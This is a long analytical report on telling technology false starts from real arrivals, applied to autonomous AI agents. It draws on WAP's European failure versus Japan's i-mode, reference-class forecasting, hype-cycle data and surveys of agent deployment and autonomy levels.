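# Telling a False Start from a Real Arrival in Forecasts about Autonomous AI Agents

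## What makes a technology a false start or a real arrival?

In technology forecasting, a false start is a technology that went on sale but was not in wide use by the date somebody had publicly forecast it would be. The mobile internet phones of 2000 are a standard case. Operators promoted them for their use of the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), a standard for showing specially adapted web pages on a small screen. In its *Telecommunication Indicator Update* (2001), the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counted about 50 million WAP phones in circulation at the end of 2000 but fewer than 5 million WAP users.

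A real arrival, unlike a false start, is a technology that many people or firms rely on for ordinary work or life and keep using after the novelty fades and the subsidies end. The two can be hard to tell apart in their first years, when both come with launches, heavy spending and confident forecasts. The same uncertainty now surrounds AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

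### Dates and claims

An announcement is a public statement that a technology will do a certain thing for certain people, usually by a certain time. Deployment is when a maker or buyer puts the technology to work in its intended setting. Take-off is the point, if it comes, when slow early sales or use turn into sustained rapid growth. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis found that the sales curve for new household durables had an elbow at take-off, with an average jump of more than 400 percent, while most marketing textbooks drew a smooth line. Many of the managers they spoke to did not know that most successful products had gone through a distinct take-off. Flat early sales are therefore weak evidence of failure, because products that later took off had them too.

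Whether an announcement came true can depend heavily on the exact date used to judge it. In 1999 the ITU forecast more than half a billion mobile phone users "by the end of this decade". Its later figures put subscribers at 725 million at the start of 2001, of whom 234 million had joined during 2000, which leaves about 491 million at the end of 1999. If the decade ended in December 1999, the total was about 9 million short of half a billion, but if it ended a year later, the total was 225 million above it. A 9 million shortfall would not make the mobile phone a false start, so a verdict also needs some tolerance around the number.

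People can later judge a forecast right or wrong only if it specifies who will use the technology, for what, where and by when. In 2001 Deutsche Telekom was still forecasting that WAP would remain the most popular mobile data format that year, according to European Sources Online's *Market forecasts in free-fall after 300 billion euro WAP gamble* (2001). That forecast only ranked formats, so it could have come true even if hardly anybody used any of them. The forecast "Mobile internet will be in wide use by 2001" was false in Europe but true in Japan, where about 22 million people had NTT DoCoMo's i-mode service by March 2001.

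### Four outcomes

Once the date has passed, an announced technology has met one of four fates.

A promised technology may never arrive. Television makers promoted 3D sets for the home from about 2010 and had largely dropped them by 2017. It may arrive later in another form, as internet access on European phones did. People took it up years later, on smartphones that showed ordinary web pages and ran apps rather than using WAP. It may also arrive late in the same form. Driverless taxis come closest to this, since those now carrying paying passengers in some cities are recognisably what firms had promised years earlier, though they are still far from available everywhere. Or it may arrive on time, like the mobile phone. By the end of 2001 there were 948 million mobile users, almost one person in six, and growth had exceeded even the most optimistic projections, according to the ITU (2002).

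Technologies in all but the last group were false starts on the promised date. The label applies only to that date, so a technology can be a false start in one year and a real arrival ten years later. Investors in the original product lose their money if the technology returns in another form, but may recover it if the same product arrives late and their funds last. A city planner or a trade union cares mainly about whether the function arrives, whoever supplies it.

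People can also change how a technology is classified by describing it more broadly or narrowly. The technology called "WAP" in 2000 never arrived, but if it is described as "the internet on a phone", it arrived later in another form. "Never" is always provisional too, since somebody may revive the idea. The only real protection against fitting the description to the outcome is to write down how broadly the forecast describes the technology before the outcome is known.

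A technology can be in wide use on the promised date and then lose most of its users once a free trial ends or curiosity wears off. It is neither a false start nor a real arrival, because it was widely used on time but people did not keep using it. A forecaster who checks only on the promised date will sometimes record a success even though most of the users are gone a year later.

### What "deployed" can mean

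Much of the evidence about new technologies comes as counts of deployments, but "deployment" can mean at least three different things. It can be a pilot in which a small group tries the system under supervision, a feature that a supplier has turned on for everyone whether or not anyone uses it, or a system doing work that nobody checks.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 claims staff who handle 10,000 claims a month. Its software supplier switches on a claims agent in all 1,000 accounts, but only one team of 20 people tries it, on 500 claims a month. The agent pays 150 of those, all for cracked windscreens, without human review. For the other 350, it prepares a payment and a team member clicks to approve it. The supplier can truthfully report 1,000 deployed seats, the entire department, and the insurer's managers can just as truthfully describe a pilot involving 2 percent of their staff. An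 auditor measuring unchecked work would find that the agent handles 1.5 percent of claims without review. But if the team approves each of the 350 payments in four seconds and never turns one down, the unchecked share is closer to 5 percent, even though the insurer's written policy hasn't changed.

That last complication is a current concern for regulated firms. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where human approvals are a formality, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than the policy states. It proposes measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless but wrong proposals that a tester has planted among the real ones.

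A system that appears to customers to work alone can also depend on hidden human labour. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Presto, which sold voice-ordering technology for drive-through restaurants, had claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. In the version that used Presto's own speech recognition, workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders.

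Careful researchers draw the line in different places too. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents. Their questionnaire separated "in active production" from "pilot or limited deployment", prototypes and retired systems, but their analysis merged production and pilots into 86 "deployed agents". Of the 20 systems they studied through interviews, 14 were in production and 6 were pilots. Including pilots is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn how engineers build such systems, and they warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common anything is. Because the 86 include pilots, they are not a count of systems that firms depend on.

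The wording of a survey question can change a national statistic. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and in November 2025 it began asking about "any business function". According to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a post by Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, measured adoption nearly doubled, to 18 percent, in the first results under the new wording. The figure stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. Both figures can be right because the Census Bureau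 samples American businesses, most of them small, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenues of a billion dollars or more. McKinsey has also redefined "AI use" several times since 2017, so its long-term trend combines answers to different questions.

### What an AI agent is

In this report, an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes several steps with tools towards a goal, without a person directing each step. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. A chatbot that answers a question from what it learned in training is not an agent, but it becomes one when a user asks it to find a cheaper flight and it searches, compares, fills in the form and pays.

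Lassiter and Bent (2026) conclude in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no widely accepted definition, and they show how the leading developers differ. OpenAI emphasizes the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes control, defining agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI researchers have also treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) contrasts this view with looser commercial usage, in which a system that chains a few calls to a language model may be called an agent.

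Counting AI agents requires deciding which systems qualify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, change things in their environment, and work from a general instruction without step-by-step guidance.

Being an agent comes in degrees, so a scale helps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same throughout.

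| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises a report on demand, completes lines of code | Plans and drives the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which literature to pursue | Comments and redirects, can pause the agent but not take over |
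| 4 | Approver | Chooses datasets and a report format, and stops for logins or consequential steps | Supplies credentials, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report and works around obstacles alone | Reads the activity log, can switch the agent off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts this scale, traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also points to the levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE publishes.

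Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. This is right as far as it goes, and it means that a higher autonomy level alone is not evidence of progress, since a supplier can raise the level by removing an approval button.

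Their own proposed test for agents, though, assigns a level that does depend on capability. The tester first runs the agent on a task with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent's level is the one at which it reaches that rate, so an agent that needs a collaborator to succeed is at level 2, whatever its makers intended. This level is more useful to a forecaster, who wants to know how much human help the work requires.

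A product rarely has a single level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, and the browser agent Perplexity Comet at 4 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and at level 5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A firm that uses AI agents could therefore divide work between people and software in almost any way.

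### Five signals, and the price of a wrong call

Counts of launches and deployments are easy to inflate, so forecasters need measures that are harder to fake and available before the outcome is known. Five candidate measures are worth testing against past cases.

- Repeat use is the share of people or firms who keep using the technology after trying it.
- Paid expansion means that customers pay a price that covers the supplier's costs, and then buy more.
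- Reduced supervision is a fall in the human help needed for each unit of work, and applies only to technologies meant to act alone.
- Work outside the showcase is performance in places and on tasks that the makers did not choose.
- Outside building is the money that third parties put into products of their own that depend on the technology.

All of these need context to interpret. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn. In early 2026, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The company's suggested reasons included a user base that had doubled in about six weeks and a shift from holiday hobby projects to tightly defined office work. If that is correct, the measure fell because the users and their tasks had changed.

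Mistakes in both directions are expensive. European operators, who had spent 105 billion dollars on licences for third-generation mobile networks by early 2001, called the arrival too early. The ITU read the spending as a gamble that every mobile subscriber would also become an internet user. Recognising a false start too late prolongs the damage. In 2001, when component makers already faced a slump in orders, Nokia was still forecasting more than 500 million handset sales that year, and a supplier who believed it would have kept building stock. The opposite mistake is to take a real arrival for a false start, as in the 1990s, when anyone who planned mobile networks on even the most optimistic projections built too little.

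How much evidence a firm needs before preparing for a technology depends on which mistake would lose it more money. Suppose it loses W if it prepares and the technology does not arrive, and M if the technology arrives and it has not prepared. If the probability of arrival is p, preparing is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, or when p exceeds W / (W + M). A firm that would lose 1 million by preparing needlessly and 4 million by failing to prepare should act at any probability above 20 percent. If the two amounts were swapped, the threshold would be 80 percent. Two firms with the same evidence and the same estimate of p can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish a probability and a date and leave the decision to the people who bear the cost.

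## How often do announced technologies fail to arrive, and how should comparison cases be chosen?

A forecaster can judge a new technology by its own particulars or by what happened to similar ones. In a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people rely far too much on the particulars, and they proposed a correction. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and finds out how those cases ended. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate and moves it towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how accurate such estimates usually are.

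Their example was an editor who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies when books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The editor's skill is therefore 0.6 of the way from guessing to perfection (2 × 0.8 − 1), and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

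Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning method called reference class forecasting. Planners collect finished projects of the same type, work out how far each ran over its budget, and raise the new estimate until the funder accepts the remaining risk of an overrun. They do not have to know what will go wrong. In guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport ministry in 2004, a rail scheme needed 40 percent on top of its estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

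The method requires a class of comparison cases, but any case belongs to many classes. John Venn, the nineteenth-century logician, asked readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten people with consumption. These figures give conflicting predictions for an Englishman with consumption. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and arithmetic cannot settle which class to use. A forecast about AI agents can be classed as a forecast about new technology, software, office products or AI, and each of these classes has a different record.

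### Counts of past forecasts

The lowest well-known count comes from Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York. He and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the preceding 20 years and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. In his book *Megamistakes* (1989), Schnaars put the accurate share at about 20 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. He drew on corporate studies, futurists and forecasts in *Newsweek*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week*. Many of these forecasts included dates and dollar figures. According to one from 1972, Goodyear's moving pavements would grow into a 6 billion dollar business in the 1980s.

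Schnaars blamed forecasters for falling in love with the technology and not asking whether buyers would get enough benefit for the price. Because he counted forecasts of markets, his figure is more relevant than most to whether a technology becomes widely used. But it comes largely from printed forecasts, and magazines have reason to prefer bold ones. He made one large exception, for computers, because even boastful predictions about them had mostly come true.

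The most closely examined list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What were they thinking?". According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), about 45 percent passed, meaning their average rating was 2 ("Okay") or better. The panel gave high ratings to pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its lowest to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

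Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list, which can be read in more than one way. Muehlhauser chooses the harsher reading because the same book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so the most likely of them had odds of 5 to 1, or 83 percent. Anything on the main list should then have been more likely than that. His inference seems sound, and it leaves a gap of about 40 percentage points between their confidence and their results.

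The 1967 list also illustrates the reference class problem. When Albright sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields, about 80 percent of those on computers and communication had come true, while no more than half had come true in any other field. In 1967, the average for the whole list would have been much too low as an estimate of the odds for a new computer product.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a later study, was stricter about dates. It tried to determine whether and when the events in 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents had happened, all of them forecast ten or more years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event fell within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Events that came too early also counted as failures. Of the 128 technology forecasts,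 47 (37 percent) succeeded. For Kahn and Wiener the figure was 12 of 32, a slightly smaller share than Albright's panel had counted as successes, though Mullins applied a different rule to a different selection from the book.

Mullins could check only 435 of the 761 forecasts in her sample, and about 150 of those 435 succeeded. If every unchecked forecast had failed, the success rate across all subjects would be about 20 percent, and if every one had succeeded, it would be above 60 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts may well be hard to check because what they described never quite happened.

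Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The last finding matters for AI agents because many forecasts about them concern effects on work.

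Some forecasts were too pessimistic. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko writes that the success of wireless telephones and computers surprised even some of the people who built them. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that in American factories the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of forecasts, while the internet of the 1990s far exceeded them.

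These counts range from about a fifth to a half, mostly because people counted different things and judged them more or less strictly. They also measure something slightly different from arrival, because many items on the 1967 list would pass if the innovation existed and had been put to use, even if few people relied on it.

### How long a successful product waits

Sales of a new product can stay flat for years before they take off. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis measured this wait for new household durables. They defined take-off as the first year in which sales growth passed a threshold, which was lower for products with larger sales because doubling from a few thousand units means less than doubling from a million. Across 16 product categories launched after the Second World War, take-off came on average six years after launch, when the price had dropped to 63 percent of its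 original level and 1.7 percent of the potential market had bought. For categories launched before the war, the average wait was 18 years. Many products took off near a price of 1,000, 500 or 100 dollars.

They then built a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not already done so. The model is h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz), where the baseline h₀(t) changes with the product's age, z stands for conditions such as price and market penetration, and β measures how strongly those conditions matter. Predictions made at launch missed the take-off year by 1.9 years on average, and predictions made a year before take-off missed it by 1.2. The lecture notes *Take-off Disruption* report that the sample contained 31 categories and question the assumption that β is the same for all of them. Golder and Tellis warn that price and sales may each affect the other,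 because makers cut prices when sales rise.

Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin repeated the analysis in 2003 for ten categories in 16 European countries. The average time to takeoff was again six years, but Scandinavian markets took off in roughly half the time of Mediterranean ones.

The average wait of six years before take-off covers only products that did take off, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of success. Golder and Tellis point out that researchers on the spread of new products often start their data at take-off, which leaves out the flat years before it. After take-off, sales across 30 categories of durable goods typically grew 45 percent a year for eight years, then fell by 15 percent and stayed below the old peak for about five years. A slump at that stage is normal for products that nearly everyone ends up owning.

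### The hype cycle and its tests

The best-known account of slumps is the hype cycle, which the analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 for Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. A breakthrough triggers publicity, expectations climb to a peak, and disappointment follows in a "trough of disillusionment". A slow recovery begins as users learn what the technology is good for, and leads to a plateau of ordinary productive use. Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve each year. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented the cycle as a way to separate hype from reality and to help firms decide when to adopt. Gartner now says that technologies usually take three to five years to move through the cycle, and concedes that some innovations "fall off along the way".

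*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) concludes that many technologies die and that nobody noticed some of the major ones even as they were becoming mainstream, according to the blog post *Worth Reading* (2020). Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, wrote it after he looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts and found none. Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, he found that object-oriented programming had become ordinary, emergent computing had vanished, and speech recognition had needed decades longer than expected. People in the technology industry often use the hype cycle to argue that disappointment is a stage on the road to success, but that would be right only if most technologies in the trough climbed out.

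The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), using more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If rising again means reaching wide use, the two figures together imply that about half of the technologies ever entered the trough. Cloud computing and social media spread without a bust, and solar power seemed to be doing the same. Web3, an attempt to rebuild the internet on blockchains, and 3D printers in every home attracted excitement for a time and had not recovered.

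These numbers are rough because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgment and choose which ones to list, so the count misses any successful technology they overlooked. Some of the six in ten may also recover later. The estimate is still the best available, and it is evidence against using the curve to reassure people that a technology in the trough will recover, since technologies have stayed there more often than they have recovered.

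The trough is also hard to locate. In 2025 The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* quoted a Gartner analyst who saw many company bosses sliding into it over generative AI. In the same months OpenAI's chief executive reported that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled since February, to 800 million. Traffic to generative AI sites had dipped between May and September 2023, but researchers cited in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* suspected that university holidays were the cause. The curve plots expectations, and managers' expectations can move in the opposite direction from people's use.

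### A model of boom and bust

Expectations can rise and fall without any change in whether the technology works. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the evidence for the hype cycle mixed and reports early simulations in which feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress reproduces the cycle's overshoot. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) derives the conditions for a bust. An AI winter is a period when money and interest drain out of AI, as happened after the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built from rules supplied by specialists.

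Their model of a single market has three quantities. Supply grows with investment and decays without it. Demand grows towards a ceiling, the size of the market, and falls as supply satisfies it. Investment rises with the amount of demand being met and otherwise decays. The model resembles the predator-prey model in ecology, with supply as the predator and demand as the prey.

The outcome then depends on α, the rate at which met demand draws in new investment. For simplicity, the model uses the same number for how quickly supply uses up demand. With the model's illustrative settings, investment is too weak below α = 0.001 and supply dies out. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. Above that, it swings between boom and bust indefinitely, even without an outside shock.

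Roman and Bertolotti then link ten technologies in a network, each connected to five others, and let progress in one raise the market ceiling of its neighbours. They call the strength of this spillover "diffusion". When diffusion or investment is high, the regular swings turn chaotic, so that two runs with almost identical starting points soon diverge. The booms and busts generally get bigger over time, and demand finally collapses to zero.

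The equations suggest that spillovers can cause a crash by enlarging the market, because both thresholds for α are inversely proportional to the market's size. If the ceiling grows fivefold, the upper threshold falls from 0.005 to about 0.001, and a rate of investment that was once barely enough to keep the market alive becomes enough to destabilise it.

The model is of limited use to forecasters. The two modellers chose its parameters to illustrate behaviour and did not fit them to AI. They compare its chaotic regime with sales of non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles whose value was largely speculative. The model does not represent whether a product works or whether customers keep it. Its final collapse to zero also fits poorly with railways and the internet, which went through financial crashes and then spread over the infrastructure that investors had paid for. The modellers' policy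 advice also seems at odds with their results, since they recommend more diffusion between technologies but their full model becomes unstable when diffusion is high. They try to reconcile the two by arguing that open standards spread connections evenly instead of concentrating them on a few dominant platforms.

The paper concludes that a new AI winter is "structurally plausible" but not inevitable, which is a fair reading of its result. The result matters here because heavy investment can produce a crash in a technology that works, so a crash alone is weak evidence that a technology has failed.

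### Choosing the cases

Any of these counts could serve as the base rate for a new computing product that has disappointed some of its buyers, but they differ widely.

| Reference class | Share that came true or recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of growing markets, largely from the 1960s and 1970s | about 20 percent | The Christian Science Monitor, on Schnaars |
| Technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead | 37 percent | Mullins |
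| Technologies in the hype cycle's trough | about 40 percent | *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* |
| The 100 innovations of 1967 | about 45 percent | Muehlhauser |
| Computing and communication forecasts on the 1967 list | about 80 percent | Albright |

An optimist will choose the bottom row and a sceptic the top one. Any probability for AI agents based on past cases depends on this choice, so a forecaster should make that choice openly and preferably report a range.

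The following sections compare individual technologies in detail, which brings a further danger of choosing cases because of how they ended. Suppose firms announced 100 technologies, 20 arrived, and newspapers gave heavy early coverage to 18 of the arrivals and 60 of the 80 failures. Someone who studies only the arrivals finds heavy coverage in 90 percent of them and takes it for a sign that a technology will arrive. But only 18 of the 78 technologies with heavy coverage arrived, or 23 percent, barely above the 20 percent for all 100.

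Comparing famous failures with famous successes avoids the mistake of looking only at successes, but it can't give a base rate. Picking three of each, for example, fixes the success rate at one half. The comparison can still show which signals differed between the two groups if those signals are unrelated to fame, which they often aren't. Failures become famous by spending a great deal of money in public, so a comparison of famous cases will make heavy spending look like a sign of failure.

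Technologies that fail quietly leave less of a record. In 1984 analysts expected computerphones, which combined a desk telephone with a personal computer, to become a billion-dollar market within a few years. Less than a year later *Business Week* examined why hardly anyone wanted one, and few people now remember the product.

Other cases were judged before their outcome was clear. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines, an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. A historian writing in 1980 would have counted the fax as a failure, but customers bought nearly 300,000 machines in 1987. Some of the failures that Schnaars listed in 1989 have also succeeded since, including the picture telephone, which returned as the video call. Counting undecided cases as failures overstates how often technologies failed, and leaving them all out biases the record towards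 technologies whose outcomes were settled quickly.

A written rule for choosing cases limits these biases but cannot remove them. This comparison includes any technology that meets three conditions.

- Somebody publicly forecast wide use by a date, so that there is a promise to check.
- A product was on sale, so that buyers and not only engineers had a say.
- Usage figures survive from the time, so that the evidence does not depend on memories that the outcome has coloured.

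WAP, expert systems and driverless cars all qualify, but human hibernation does not, because nobody could buy it. The rule also excludes technologies that spread with little announcement, so it cannot show how often that happens. This limitation is acceptable for a question about AI agents, which their makers have announced loudly. Agents also qualify, though their outcome is still undecided. Gartner (2026) reports that 17 percent of organisations have deployed them and that more than 60 percent expect to within two years, a forecast specific enough for later readers to check.

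Only three false starts pass, and all are textbook examples, chosen partly because people wrote a lot about them. Three cases can't establish a pattern, because a warning sign that appears in only half of all false starts would still appear in all three one time in eight by chance. A signal that separates false starts from real arrivals is therefore credible only if there is also a plausible reason why it should, such as the link between customers who stop using a product and a market that stops growing.

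## Why did WAP fail in Europe while mobile internet spread in Japan?

Mobile internet allows an unusually close comparison between a false start and a real arrival. Phone companies in Europe and Japan began selling it about a year apart, to people who had already adopted mobile phones. By the end of 2000, nearly 27 million people in Japan had signed up, while fewer than one in ten of the world's WAP phones was being used for WAP.

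### How WAP worked

Phones of the late 1990s had screens a few lines high, weak processors and slow connections, so they could not display ordinary web pages. In June 1997 Nokia, Ericsson, Motorola and Phone.com, a Californian software company, launched the WAP Forum to agree on a substitute.

Publishers wrote WAP pages in WML (Wireless Markup Language), a format for small screens, instead of the web's HTML. When a customer chose a link, the phone sent the request to a gateway, a computer that the phone company usually ran. *WAP Application Usability in GSM Markets* (Smethers, 2000) explains that the gateway fetched the page over the internet, converted it to WAP's own protocols and sent it to a small browser in the phone. On Europe's GSM networks, all this happened during a data call. The phone dialled in, as a home computer did through a modem, and the customer paid by the minute until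 the call ended, including the time spent waiting.

The gateway also let phone companies limit what customers could reach. In late 1999 the research firm Forrester estimated that up to a third of Europe's mobile operators, with more than half of all subscribers, would block sites other than their partners'.

Phones that followed the common standard still behaved differently. Some showed WML's list element as a pop-up menu, for example, while others showed it as a set of links for moving around the site. A page that relied on it could work well on one phone and badly on another. Most European developers used Nokia's software kit, so many of their pages worked well only on the Nokia 7110. Smethers, who made this complaint, worked for Phone.com and had a commercial interest in blaming rival browsers, but other evidence supports the complaint.

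### The forecasts, and an early objection

In late 1999, Forrester forecast that a third of Europeans, more than 219 million people, would regularly use internet services on their phones by 2004. Forrester's *By 2005 Two Distinct Groups Of WAP Users Will Emerge* predicted 41 million mobile internet users in Britain by 2005, out of a population of about 59 million. IDC, another research firm, expected mobile commerce in Western Europe to grow more than 700-fold, from $51.2 million to $37.7 billion in 2004. *Development of Mobile Phone Markets* (Norta, 2000), a set of slides by a Nokia vice-president, cites a prediction that 16 million Europeans would trade shares on WAP phones.

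In *End-users shape mobile information society*, Nokia's chief executive, Ollila (2000), forecast that web-connected phones would outnumber internet-connected personal computers in 2003. By December Nokia had moved the date to as early as 2002 and expected the market for web phones to reach about 200 million in 2001, according to CNNfn's *Nokia* (2000). Ollila had some reason for confidence, because Nokia had projected in 1992 that the world would buy about 40 million mobile phones in 1999, and actual sales were about 275 million. But people bought those phones to make calls, so the sales were weak evidence of demand for web pages.

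Khare (1999) predicted WAP's failure in May of that year, before most Europeans could buy a WAP phone. *W\* Effect Considered Harmful* described two ways to connect phones to the internet. Engineers could treat a phone as one more computer and slim down the existing standards, for instance with a compact version of HTML, or they could start again, as the WAP Forum had. The internet has separate layers of rules for moving data, securing it, requesting a page and describing the page's contents, and WAP had its own incompatible version of nearly all of them.

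Khare objected mainly that this cut phones off from the web. Software could not easily convert HTML pages into WML, so publishers had to write everything twice. The new formats also suited the handsets of 1999 so closely that early adopters would be stuck with those formats as phones improved. Even the engineering gains were doubtful. WAP's compression method put a table of common phrases at the front of each file, so customers had nothing to read when the first data arrived.

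He also noticed an odd incentive at Phone.com, which charged manufacturers no royalties on its browser and earned its money by selling gateways to operators. The price depended on an operator's total number of subscribers, whether or not they used WAP, so Phone.com's revenue could grow for some time even if nobody used it.

Khare concluded that WAP could not succeed in the long run, but called it "already a success for the near term" because the WAP Forum had 91 members, including manufacturers with 90 percent of handset shipments. His long-run prediction was correct, but WAP did not succeed with customers in the near term either.

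### What people did with WAP phones

National and company figures are consistent with the ITU's low worldwide count of WAP users. In September 2000 the German operator D2 said that its average WAP customer used the service for less than a minute a day, according to Mauldin (2000), in *WAP Struggles to Gain Acceptance*, a digest of a *Washington Post* story. Out-Law News' *WAP disappoints users* reports a 2001 British survey by the research firm J.D. Power. It found that 68 percent of households had a mobile phone, nearly one in ten of those had a WAP phone, and only one in three WAP phones was used for the internet, which comes to roughly 2 percent of British households. Among mobile owners without a WAP phone, the share interested in mobile internet had fallen from one in three to one in four within a year.

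Business customers, whom the operators had most wanted, were giving up too. The research firm Meta Group reported in 2001 that 80 to 90 percent of corporate users with WAP phones had stopped using them for data, though the figure for Europe and Asia was lower, at up to 65 to 75 percent, according to Internet News' *Study Finds Corporate Users Giving Up on WAP-Enabled Phones*. Yet in February 2001, Meta had warned companies that they risked alienating customers if they did not offer wireless services within one to two years, according to Datamation's *WAP's Big Nap*.

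David MacQueen, of the Scottish developer The Games Kitchen, objected that surveys of professionals missed the people who enjoyed WAP. He said professionals had laptops, while his company's game Wireless Pets got 40,000 plays a week. He was probably right about WAP's natural customers, since games and other entertainment later sold well on European phones. But D2's count covered all its WAP customers and J.D. Power surveyed households, and both found little use.

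The best evidence on why people gave up comes from *WAP Usability* (Ramsay and Nielsen, 2000), a small field study by the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. In August and September 2000, Ramsay and Nielsen lent WAP phones for a week each to 20 Londoners who were interested in WAP but had never used it. Half had a Nokia 7110e on the Orange network and half an Ericsson R320s on BT Cellnet. A researcher taught each person the basics, timed them on set tasks with a five-minute limit on each, and timed them again a week later.

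| Task | Average time and successes, first session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| World headlines from the phone's built-in portal | 76 seconds, 20 of 20 | 64 seconds, 17 of 20 |
| World headlines from another portal | 65 seconds, 19 of 20 | 114 seconds, 18 of 20 |
| Headlines from *The Guardian* | 53 seconds, 19 of 20 | 47 seconds, 19 of 20 |
| A television programme | 159 seconds, 20 of 20 | 97 seconds, 17 of 20 |
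| The local weather forecast | 164 seconds, 18 of 20 | 115 seconds, 14 of 20 |

People usually get much faster with a new product after a week's practice, sometimes ten times faster. With WAP the gains were small, and the table may make WAP look better than it was. The averages appear to leave out people who failed, because the longest time for the weather forecast was 299 seconds although two people had failed to find it. If so, some of the later improvement may only reflect slow users dropping out of the average. In the second session, only 7 of the 20 could find travel information for their journey home.

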